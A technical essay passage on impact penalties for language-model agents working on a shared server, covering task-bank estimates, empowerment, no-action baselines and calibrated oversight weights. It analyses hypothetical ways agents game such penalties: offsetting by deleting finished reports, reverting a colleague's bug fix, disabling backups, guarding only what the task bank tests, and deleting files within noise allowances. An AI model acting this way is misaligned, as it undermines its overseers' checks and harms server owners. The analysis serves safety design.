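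Task deadlines also affect the estimate. If the customer needed her contract by six this evening, an administrator could still restore it from last night's backup, which the nightly job overwrites at two in the morning. If everything in the task bank were due before then, deleting the uploads would look almost harmless.

No published experiment appears to use a task bank like this as an impact penalty. The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which keeps the form of AUP but has language models score actions for suspicious code or ethical problems, not for their effect on future tasks.

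### The number of rollouts

The direct way to estimate $p_i^a$ is to fork the server, run the command in the fork, give task $i$ to an agent there and check whether it succeeds. The scaffold repeats this many times, and does the same in forks where the command has not run. With $n$ independent rollouts in each branch, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_i^\varnothing(1-p_i^\varnothing) + p_i^a(1-p_i^a)}{n}}$$

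When both probabilities are near 0.9, the numerator is about $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. A standard error of 0.01 then requires

$$n \approx \frac{0.18}{0.01^2} = 1{,}800$$

rollouts per branch and task. Five tasks and two branches make 18,000 rollouts for a single command. If each takes five minutes, that is 1,500 hours of machine time. The candidate commands can share the no-op branch, so comparing all three needs 36,000 rollouts instead of 54,000.

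Large losses take far fewer rollouts to detect. With 72 rollouts per branch and task, the standard error is 0.05, which is small enough to detect that deleting the uploads ruins the contract task. But suppose the server holds 300 contracts and the task is to fetch one chosen at random, with a success rate of 0.9. Deleting one contract lowers this rate by 0.003, and each branch would need 80,000 rollouts for that loss to be twice the standard error. A task that named the deleted contract would show the loss within a few runs, but the task bank would then need a task for every contract.

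Sampling noise also makes harmless commands look harmful. If a command has no effect, the estimated differences scatter around zero, but the formula counts negative differences as zero, so the average penalty is about 0.4 standard errors. At a standard error of 0.05, each harmless command gets a penalty of about 0.02, and a hundred of them get 2 in total, ten times the penalty for deleting the uploads. AUP's absolute values would double this. A scaffold could avoid much of the problem by setting the penalty to zero whenever a snapshot shows no change in the features it tracks.

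### Cheaper estimates and their bias

Many rollouts fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the command, such as a network outage or an unlucky choice by the model. If both branches face the same outages and use the same random numbers, these failures cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation $\rho$ between paired outcomes, the required number of pairs becomes

$$n \approx \frac{0.18\,(1-\rho)}{0.01^2}$$

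which is 180 for $\rho = 0.9$.

Pairing can also detect harm that doesn't change the average. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who knocks over a vase 10% of the time when walking into a room. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the others. If it saved the vase in that 10% and broke it in a different 10%, the average would stay the same. They therefore want to compare the two branches under the same random events, but find it unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

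For a language-model agent, the random numbers stop helping once the two branches print different text. For example, after the agent deletes the cache, a disk-usage command shows a different figure, and the model may then act differently. The scaffold can still give both branches the same outside events by replaying recorded uploads and messages. But replay biases the penalty, because the recorded users never received the agent's email. The penalty therefore misses any time they would have spent reading it and any files they would have deleted in response.

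Asking a judge model for the probabilities takes far less compute, because five tasks and two branches need only ten answers instead of 18,000 rollouts. If the judge overestimates both branches by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction, but other errors remain. For example, a judge that has no information about the two o'clock backup job will overestimate the chance of recovering the uploads, and averaging a thousand of its answers will reduce the noise without correcting that error.

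A judge's raw score cannot be treated as a measurement until someone has calibrated it against real outcomes. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a formal definition of an agent's influence and data on the effects of the agent's actions, then asked it to rate that influence. The ratings were 10 to 25 times too high, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for scores from 0 to 10 while the true values were mostly fractions of a bit.

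A designer could combine the two methods by having the judge screen the whole bank and running rollouts on the tasks where it predicts a loss. The designer should also run rollouts on some randomly chosen tasks to find losses that the judge misses.

### Empowerment

Empowerment avoids the need for a task bank because it names no goal. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states, or how much knowing the action helps to predict what happens later:

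$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $s_*$ is a state at a randomly chosen later time. If an agent picks among four commands with equal probability and each leads to a different state, its empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the commands lead to the same state, its empowerment is 1.5 bits, and if all four do, it is zero.

Song and colleagues estimate this quantity from transcripts with an algorithm called EELMA. Each training example consists of an observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and a later observation $o_*$. A text-embedding model turns them into vectors, and small neural networks learn to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other transcripts. They learn to do this both with and without the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

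$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o_t, a_t)^\top \psi(o_*) - \phi(o_t)^\top \psi(o_*)\big]$$

The networks $\phi$ and $\psi$ produce vectors whose product is high when the later observation fits what came before. Because EELMA compares embeddings, it can treat two descriptions of the same state as similar, whereas counting exact strings treats them as different states. In a text gridworld with varied wording, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for counting. It was less reliable for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where its average estimate in one comparison with varied wording was 0.025 bits and the true value was 0.295.

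Song and colleagues then tested whether agents with more empowerment perform better at tasks. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, although each figure is based on only four models. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, and the correlation for all sites combined was 0.39.

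Empowerment scores can rise without the agent becoming more capable, which would matter for a penalty. In τ-bench's retail tasks, where agents handle customer service through tool calls, smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they made up many invalid calls and got back many different error messages. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its score without helping it do the tasks. Deleting a folder that many programs need could likewise produce many different errors and look like a gain in influence.

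Song and colleagues built EELMA to evaluate agents and leave its use as a training objective to future work. A penalty based on EELMA could miss some losses because EELMA measures the influence an agent has under its usual behaviour. An agent that never opens the uploads folder could lose the whole folder without any change in its score. Krakovna and colleagues had already objected that empowerment ignores which options the agent has. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase that then breaks, its empowerment could stay the same. Swapping a hundred contracts for a hundred empty files on a server could also leave the number of options unchanged.

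Empowerment may be better at detecting gains in access. Song and colleagues modified one WebArena site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, while typing an invalid one scored −0.112. The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment cannot. A penalty based on this estimate could detect when an agent gains access that its task doesn't require, which a formula that counts only losses would miss.

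### Which tasks belong in the bank

Random goals work as poorly on a server here as they do in AUP. A random goal might require a particular temporary file to contain a particular string, so using many such goals would penalize the agent for cleaning up temporary files.

Past requests are a better source of future tasks. A company's support tickets show what people ask for and how often, and those frequencies suggest how to weight the tasks. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. But a history of requests underrepresents rare tasks, some of which are among the most important. If the company needs to restore a whole database about once a year, a month of tickets has only about an 8% chance of including that request. A designer would have to manually add restoring backups, answering an audit and recovering from a break-in, and give them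 more weight than their frequency suggests.

The agent's incompetence can also remove a task from the penalty. If the agent that performs the rollouts can never complete a tax audit, even with every record intact, then $p_i^\varnothing$ and $p_i^a$ are both zero, and deleting the tax records incurs no penalty. The filter was meant to exclude tasks that are impossible in the environment, but it also excludes tasks that are too hard for this agent.

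An agent that knows the task bank could learn to protect only what those tasks test. Drawing new tasks for each penalty calculation from a larger set hidden from the agent would make this harder.

### The agent's options and the owner's

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all measure what the agent can do afterwards, but the server's owner cares about what they can do themselves. If the agent changes the administrator's password and remembers the new one, it can still complete every task in the bank, but the administrator can't log in. If the agent gives up access it no longer needs, AUP would penalize the lost options even though the owner loses nothing, which might discourage a sensible security measure.

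Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this by adding other people's prospects to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its last reward becomes

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and each $V$ is a guess at how well someone else could do from $s'$. The coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others. A second version replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were. A further version considers only the person who would be worst off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach only in gridworlds, and it assumes that the agent already has a distribution over other people's value functions.

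With a task bank, a designer could approximate the owner's prospects by running the rollouts with a new agent that has the owner's account and permissions but not the first agent's history. The new agent would fail at any task where the changed password locked the owner out. If the first agent had moved the contracts to an obscure folder, the new one would have to find them again, as the owner would. But the server has several kinds of users, so the designer would need separate rollouts for the customer, the engineer and the administrator, which multiplies the amount of sampling.

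The simulated owner may also be more capable than the real one. A language model can search the whole disk for a misplaced contract in seconds, while a customer might conclude that the company had lost it. The rollouts would then underestimate the harm.

Measuring empowerment also requires choosing whose influence to measure. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains assistants to increase the influence of the person they work with. According to its ethics statement, training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

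## Choosing the no-action comparison

The penalties in the task-bank example compare each command with ending the turn at four in the afternoon, and a different comparison would give the same command a different penalty. If the designer compares the server at seven the next morning with its state at four, the penalty also counts everything that customers, colleagues and scheduled jobs did overnight. Comparing the server at seven with one on which the agent did nothing leaves those changes out, but the agent can then lower its penalty by undoing the work the engineer asked for.

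### Three baselines

Write $s_0$ for the state in which the agent starts, and $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ if the agent does nothing for one step. In a world without chance, the standard baselines at time $t$ are

| Baseline | State $s'_t$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | The world as the agent found it |
| Inaction since the start | $I^t(s_0)$ | The world if the agent had done nothing for all $t$ steps |
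| Stepwise inaction | $I(s_{t-1})$ | The world if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

Armstrong and Levinstein use a slightly different version of the second baseline, in which nobody ever turns the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence may influence its environment. On the shared server they differ a lot. An engineer who has handed the job to an agent will probably go home, and the disk fills up, whereas without an agent the engineer would probably have freed the space by hand.

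Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise version, point out that each baseline assumes something about what keeps the world in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already in order. The baseline of inaction since the start assumes that processes already under way will put it in order. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to the agent's actions, which allows for people who react to the agent.

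### The conveyor-belt tests

Krakovna and colleagues built two boards in 2018 to distinguish the baselines. Each has a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after every action. On the first board, the belt carries the sushi dish from the previous section towards the person who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. On the second, the belt carries a vase that breaks when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20 steps.

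| Baseline | Sushi dish | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility took the dish off the belt | All penalties passed |
| Inaction since the start | All penalties passed | Five of eight variants put the vase back on the belt, two passed, one gave mixed results |
| Stepwise inaction | All penalties passed | All penalties passed |

Taking the dish is called interference because the agent prevents a change that somebody else is making. The starting state contains uneaten sushi, so the agent incurs a penalty once the person has eaten it. Putting the vase back is called offsetting. The vase breaks in the no-action branch, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step while the vase is intact, and it can end the penalty by letting the vase break after collecting the reward. Relative reachability passed this test when it ignored distance and counted only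 losses, because taking a vase off a belt removes no options and the agent therefore has nothing to offset.

An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi board and 0.98 on the vase board, where 1 is the best score. The boards therefore test whether a penalty adds a fault, not whether it prevents one. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with AUP. Their agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person when the penalty was measured from the starting state, and returned a rescued vase to the belt when it was measured against inaction since the start. With the stepwise comparison, the agent did neither. Their agents planned ahead while Krakovna's learned by trial and error, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the training method.

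### The same failures in software

Suppose an agent is working on a code repository, and its penalty is the difference between the repository now and a snapshot from when the agent started. If a colleague then commits a bug fix, the agent is penalized for that change at every later step, and it can remove the penalty by reverting the fix.

Relative reachability with $\gamma_r = 1$ would not have this effect, because the old version stays in the repository's history. But it would penalize the nightly backup, which permanently removes whatever existed only in the previous copy. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the backup job when the baseline is the starting state.

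Offsetting can happen whenever the reward comes before the end of the session. If the engineer asks for a usage report, the agent can deliver it, collect the reward and then delete the report to match the no-action branch, where no report exists. If the task is to free disk space, the agent could rebuild the build cache once the engineer has checked the result. Offsetting requires a step after delivery, so it is possible for an agent that keeps running in the background but not for one whose session ends on delivery.

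### Bringing delayed harm into the comparison

The stepwise baseline avoids both failures but, in its simplest form, misses delayed harm. Suppose that at 4 p.m. the agent schedules a script to delete the old uploads at 1 a.m. Right after the command, the two branches differ only by one line in the schedule, which the agent could still remove, so no option has disappeared and the relative reachability penalty is zero. When the script runs, the comparison starts from a state that already contains the schedule entry, so the uploads disappear in both branches and the penalty is again zero.

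Krakovna and colleagues close this gap with inaction rollouts. At four, a program takes the states with and without the new entry and simulates what follows from each if the agent does nothing.

| Time | With the schedule entry | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | Uploads on the disk | Uploads on the disk |
| 1 am | Script deletes the uploads, most of which are still in the backup | Uploads on the disk |
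| 2 am | Backup job copies the deletion | Backup job copies the uploads |
| 3 am | No copy left | Uploads on the disk and in the backup |

For each option $x$, such as retrieving one customer's contract, the program then computes a rollout value, a weighted average of how available the option is along the branch:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

Let $V_x$ be 1 while somebody can still retrieve the contract and 0 afterwards, with one step per hour. If the agent doesn't schedule the script, the rollout value is 1. If it does, the contract is available for ten steps, from four in the afternoon until two in the morning, and the rollout value is $1 - \gamma^{10}$. The loss is therefore $\gamma^{10}$, or about 0.90 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent incurs this loss at four in the afternoon, when it can still decide not to schedule the script.

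The loss also depends on the length of a step. With one step per second and the same $\gamma$, two in the morning is 36,000 steps away and the loss shrinks to about $10^{-157}$. An agent that issues commands every few seconds therefore needs a discount based on clock time.

Turner and colleagues use a simpler rule, comparing the branches at one future moment. Their agents looked ahead as far as time step 9. With hourly steps, a comparison nine hours after four o'clock would happen at one in the morning, an hour before the loss becomes permanent. The formula from Krakovna and colleagues covers all later moments, but their fast way of computing it works only in deterministic environments, so they could not run it on the off-switch board.

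In later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the simulator of inaction with the agent's own experience of waiting, and assumed that nothing changes in states where the agent had never waited. The results on their gridworlds were similar. A server's monitoring records could also replace the simulator, and would show that the disk fills at 4 GB an hour. But a newly scheduled script has no record, so assuming that nothing changes would make it look harmless.

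### Undoing a delayed effect

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo its earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once it is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

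The same thing can happen when an agent opens a firewall port to copy files to another machine. It incurs a penalty for the risk of a break-in when it opens the port, and closing the port doesn't reduce that penalty. Under AUP, closing the port could add a second penalty, because it changes what the agent can do compared with leaving the port open.

For this reason Krakovna and colleagues now recommend a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, which they also used for their future-task filter. Closing the port brings the server closer to that baseline and lowers the penalty. To keep the agent from undoing the task itself, they propose rewarding it in every state where the task is complete, instead of at the moment of completion, so that an agent that deletes its report loses the reward.

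Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harm that comes with the completed task. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown. For a request such as "free at least 100 GB", the second and third seem manageable, since a program can check the disk once, at nine the next morning, whether or not the agent is still running. The first remains because somebody still has to weigh the reward against the penalty.

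*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, adds that comparing the world with one where the agent has been inactive since the start encourages it to reverse its earlier actions, regardless of the harm this causes. If an agent moved a company's mailboxes to a new server last month, moving them back would bring the world closer to the baseline but disrupt everyone who has adapted to the change.

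Lindner and colleagues suggest using causes to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting. The agent should not undo the consequences of the finished task, but it may undo anything else. In the usage-report example, the report on the manager's desk is a consequence of the task and the open port is not. They would identify these consequences from a causal graph of the environment, but nobody has such a graph for a company server. They leave tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem.

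Researchers have not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

### What counts as doing nothing for a text agent

A gridworld's designer defines its no-op, but for an agent that produces text, several outputs could count as doing nothing, and they lead to different futures. The table below applies the losses-only formula and the five invented tasks from the previous section to the shared server, using a different no-op as the comparison in each row.

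| No-op | Delete the cache now | Delete old uploads now | End the session now |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Run a disk-usage command, then end the session | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Output nothing for one turn, then carry on (this agent would delete the uploads) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Ask the engineer (who answers "delete the cache") | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the disk also fills up in the comparison branch, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it fill. Ending the session is a reasonable no-op for a task bank that measures what the owner can do, but it does not work for AUP, which measures what the agent can do. The agent can collect no more reward for any auxiliary goal after the session ends, so every $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ is zero, and the scale by which AUP divides the penalty is also zero.

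If the no-op is waiting instead, the penalty can stop the agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced all the auxiliary values to zero, which made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The reward for finishing was therefore $1 - \lambda$, so the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. A text agent under the same rule would keep its session open indefinitely.

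A read-only command gives the same result as ending the session, provided the agent stops afterwards and the command only reads. The second condition needs checking because, as Kovalenko and Redchych point out, the read-only marks that developers put on tools are only advisory.

Outputting nothing for one turn is the most literal translation of the gridworld no-op. It is also the most dangerous, because if the comparison branch then continues with the agent's usual behaviour, any harm the agent would have done a minute later becomes part of the baseline. This is why deleting the uploads gets no penalty in the third row. To avoid this, the agent must output nothing for the rest of the branch, which amounts to ending the session.

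Asking the user has a precedent as a baseline in a 2021 blog post by Kosoy. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy considers an agent that can hand each decision to a human, and proposes using the expected performance of an agent that always does so as the reference value. The proposal concerns performance, but it can also be applied to side effects. On the server, this baseline gives no penalty for deleting the cache, because the engineer would have approved it, and penalizes the agent for letting the disk fill. It also requires predicting the engineer's answer. If the engineer would have said to wait until the five o'clock release was out, deleting the cache right away would again incur a penalty of 0.16. If the scaffold actually asks, it gets the real answer, and the penalty adds little.

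Some recent work runs branches of this kind for other purposes. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) starts rollouts from a saved checkpoint to compare acting, gathering more evidence, asking the user and escalating to a human. It records success, interaction overhead and critical errors, and uses the results to teach an agent which to choose. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists nine interventions, including asking for clarification, requesting approval and blocking the operation. Each branch shares its history and environment snapshot with the original run up to the decision.

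Blocking is probably the closest match to the stepwise no-op, since the agent chooses a command and a program then prevents it from running. But the agent will normally see the refusal and try something else, so the designer again has to stop the branch at the refusal. Neither work computes an impact penalty.

### When stopping does the damage

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's order records to a new database format. It takes the shop offline, copies the records, connects the shop to the new tables and brings it back online. If the agent stops acting halfway through, the shop stays offline.

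A stepwise baseline then fails to penalize other damage that doing nothing would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the migration, tonight's invoices will not go out in the no-action branch because the shop is offline. If the agent also breaks the invoice program, the invoices fail in both branches and the agent receives no penalty.

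Such a baseline can also favour the harmful choice. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a driving agent that concludes that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. AUP would penalise the agent for bringing the shop back online, because that greatly changes what the agent can do, but not for leaving it offline.

Rollouts also cause a problem at the start of the migration. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent may jump, but the inaction rollout does not let it plan the landing. Similarly, when the agent takes the shop offline, the rollout predicts that the shop will stay offline forever, and the penalty may be high enough to prevent any migration. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy. This works if the agent finishes the migration, but a crash or a revoked permission halfway through would leave the shop offline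 even though the rollout predicted that it would come back. Only the branch with the action should continue this way, for the reason given in the third row of the table above.

Krakovna and colleagues propose a better default for the car, such as following the road, but add that this "can be challenging to define in a task-independent way". The migration has the same problem, because a sensible default would be to run a tested script that restores the old tables and brings the shop back online, and somebody has to write that script for each migration. If the whole migration fits into one transaction, the database cancels it when the agent stops halfway and the old tables remain in use, so doing nothing is safe again.

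Comparing against inaction since the start also helps, because the shop is online in that branch and the agent incurs a penalty for every hour the shop is offline. This comparison fails when the agent takes over a migration that a person has already begun, as it does in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent that takes over a moving car.

These cases reflect a disagreement about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because outcomes the agent did not cause are not its side effects. The second view fits the filling disk, which the agent did not cause and which the task reward already covers. It fits the half-finished migration only if the default starts before the agent took the shop offline. The stepwise baseline starts afterwards, so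 it treats a danger the agent created as if it existed before the agent acted.

### Two idle branches also differ

In a deterministic gridworld, two runs in which the agent does nothing are identical, but on a server they differ. Even in two forks of the same machine, programs finish in a different order and temporary files get different random names. If the forks also receive live traffic at different times, their uploads will differ as well. Comparing one action branch with one no-action branch would attribute all of these differences to the agent.

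Because some cells in SafeLife appear at random, Wainwright and Eckersley compare distributions instead of single states. A program samples 1,000 successive states after the agent's run, does the same for a run without the agent, and computes how often each cell is alive in each set. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two patterns, which is roughly how much life has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. They also compared two runs without the agent. The distance was exactly zero on boards without randomness. On random boards, it was about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells and shrank with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so 4,000 samples would reduce it to about 5%.

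They used this score only to test agents, not to train them. It also assumes that successive states of one run can stand in for samples from many runs. That holds for patterns that keep repeating or regrowing, but not for a disk that fills up or a backup that the nightly job overwrites. On a server, the score would need several parallel no-action branches.

Software testers use a similar control. Twitter's *Diffy* sends each request to three copies of a service, one running new code and two running the same old code. Differences between the two old copies' responses show how much responses vary without a code change. Typical causes are timestamps and random values (InfoQ, 2015).

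Nobody appears to have built this control into an impact penalty for a language-model agent, but a simple version would work as follows. The scaffold runs $m$ no-action branches and one branch with the proposed command. For each feature $j$ that the penalty tracks, it records the value $x_{ij}^\varnothing$ in each no-action branch $i$ and the value $x_j^a$ in the action branch. It then counts only the part that lies outside the range of the no-action branches:

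$$e_j = \max\Big(x_j^a - \max_i x_{ij}^\varnothing,\;\; \min_i x_{ij}^\varnothing - x_j^a,\;\; 0\Big)$$

Suppose free disk space at 7 p.m. ranges from 46 to 50 GB across the no-action branches. If it is 49 GB after a harmless command, the command incurs no penalty. If it is 198 GB after the agent deletes the cache, the agent is penalized for the 148 GB above that range. An old contract's text is the same in every no-action branch, so any change to it is penalized in full.

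Two no-action branches are too few. If a command has no effect and the feature varies continuously, the action branch is one more draw from the same distribution as the $m$ no-action branches, and it falls outside their range with probability $2/(m+1)$. That is 67% for two branches and 10% for nineteen, although the action branch will usually fall only slightly outside. Two are enough for Diffy because it makes a new comparison for every request, whereas an agent runs a given command once. The scaffold can at least reuse the same nineteen branches for every command the agent is considering at that moment.

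The forks must also vary as much as the real server does. Forks without network access receive no uploads, so they would vary too little unless the scaffold fed them different samples of recorded traffic. Feeding every fork the same recording, as in the paired rollouts of the previous section, removes most of the variation instead of measuring it. This method needs fewer branches, but differences in timing remain.

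Any such allowance also lets the agent do some damage within it. If customers delete between zero and five of their uploads in a typical hour, and the penalty tracks only the number of uploads, the agent could delete a few uploaded contracts without being penalized. Tracking each contract separately would expose these deletions, because any particular contract rarely disappears without the agent's involvement.

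## Turning the estimates into a penalty on actions

Forks, task banks and no-action branches produce an estimate for each command, which affects the agent's behavior only if a program uses it. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward while training the model. A scaffold can instead subtract it from the scores of the commands an agent proposes, or it can block a command or ask a person about it when the estimate is too high.

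### Training against the penalty

The gridworld agents all had the penalty in their training reward. An agent trained this way maximizes the sum of its later rewards, so it can learn to avoid steps that lead to later penalties, and it no longer needs the estimator after training. But training requires a penalty for every step. At the earlier figure of 18,000 rollouts per command for a bank of five tasks, 1,000 training sessions of 20 commands each would take 360 million rollouts. A judge model would need far less compute, but training would then reward the agent for any damage the judge fails to detect.

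There is little evidence on how well this would work for language models. Kovalenko and Redchych observe that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at evaluation time. In their simulated office, training models on mistakes labelled by a checking program did no better than training on the correct runs alone. None of their versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear in an unfamiliar task.

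*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a small penalty can change what a language-model agent learns. It compares two agents trained with identical settings, except that one had a penalty weighted at 1/40 of the reward for success. Over 100 training steps, the penalized agent reduced its repeated observations much faster and visited many more distinct states. That penalty was meant to improve exploration, but an impact penalty could easily reduce it.

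### Choosing or blocking commands at run time

A scaffold can apply the penalty at run time without retraining the model, and it has to compute the penalty only for the few commands under consideration. However, it can choose only among the commands that the agent proposes. If all of them delete uploads in different ways, the best remaining choice is the no-op. The scaffold also ignores penalties on later steps unless the agent's own scores already account for them.

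Blocking is simpler, since the scaffold compares the penalty $d$ with a fixed limit. Weighing the penalty against the task also amounts to a limit, but one that depends on the task's value. If a command is worth $u$ more than the no-op, the agent should run it when

$$u - \lambda d > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } d < u/\lambda$$

Because a fixed limit leaves out $u$, it can forbid breaking eggs no matter how much the omelette is worth, as Krakovna and colleagues object. POLAR's veto on calls it cannot undo has the same weakness.

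Lindner and colleagues suggest asking the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. A wrong estimate then takes up somebody's attention instead of stopping the task. This helps most when the task reward and the penalty conflict, but given the false-alarm figures for irreversible commands, the person may get many unnecessary questions.

### The disk-space choice at two weights

The engineer wants at least 100 GB freed on the shared server. Suppose deleting old uploads frees the most space and earns a reward of 1, deleting the cache earns 0.9, and running the email script earns 0.2. The penalties come from the five-task bank, and all the figures are invented.

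| Action | Task reward | Penalty | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old uploads | 1.0 | 0.19 | **0.62** | 0.05 |
| Delete the cache | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.58 | **0.10** |
| Run the email script | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 |
| End the turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent deletes the uploads when λ is below about 3.3 and deletes the cache when λ is between about 3.3 and 5.6. Above that range, it ends its turn and the disk fills up.

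Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. They suggest lowering it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be very small, a point they take from Armstrong and Levinstein, and that lowering λ in fixed steps can miss it. On the server, if the designer starts λ at 9 and lowers it in steps of 3, the agent does nothing when λ is 9 or 6 and deletes customer uploads when λ is 3.

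A limit on the penalty may be easier to state than a weight. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, so a penalized problem can have the same solution as a constrained one. On the server, limiting the penalty to at most 0.17 selects deleting the cache, as does any λ in the useful range. With only a few candidate commands, though, a limit and a weight don't always select the same one. A limit of 0.05 would select the email script, which no λ selects, because deleting the cache scores higher when λ is below 5 and ending the turn scores higher when λ is above 5.

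### Scaling

The useful range of λ also depends on the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying the task reward by a constant requires multiplying λ by the same constant to keep the best policy unchanged. A model that rates its commands from 0 to 10 therefore needs a λ ten times as large as one that gives the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

AUP's scale factor removes the units of the auxiliary goals, but it can penalize an agent more for repairing a server than for crashing it. Suppose we use the success probabilities in the task bank as stand-ins for Q-values. They add up to 3.60 if the agent does nothing on the working server, and to 0.95 after a crash that makes every task except the invoice report impossible. A command that causes the crash changes the total by 2.65, so its scaled penalty is $2.65/3.60 \approx 0.74$. A command that repairs the server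 changes the total by the same amount, but the scale is now only 0.95, so its penalty is $2.65/0.95 \approx 2.8$, almost four times as large. Counting only losses would remove the penalty on the repair, but it would also remove AUP's protection against an agent that avoids shutdown.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati introduce Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which adjusts λ while the agent works, based on the agent's mistakes. CCO appears to be the most direct use of AUP's form with language models so far.

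1. In state $s$, the agent proposes a few actions, always including a baseline action $a_0(s)$, and gives each one a utility score $U(s,a)$.
2. A group of $N$ overseers scores the same actions. An overseer $q_i$ can be a smaller language model, a Q-function or anything else that returns a number.
3. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for the baseline:

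$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

4. The system executes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, choosing the baseline if there is a tie.
5. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the action broke a rule, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The user sets the target loss rate $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one violation, which matches the target of one in twenty. CCO has no scale factor because the updates adapt λ to the size of the penalties.

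The rule adjusts λ to bring violations to the target level rather than to zero. While no violations occur, λ keeps falling and can become negative. A negative weight would reward the agent for differing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati prevented this in their coding experiment by keeping λ at or above zero, but their general algorithm doesn't include this limit.

### What the bound guarantees

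Overman and Bayati prove that after steps 0 to $t$ the average loss satisfies

$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t} \ell_k \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the agent chooses the baseline in every state. The proof is short. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

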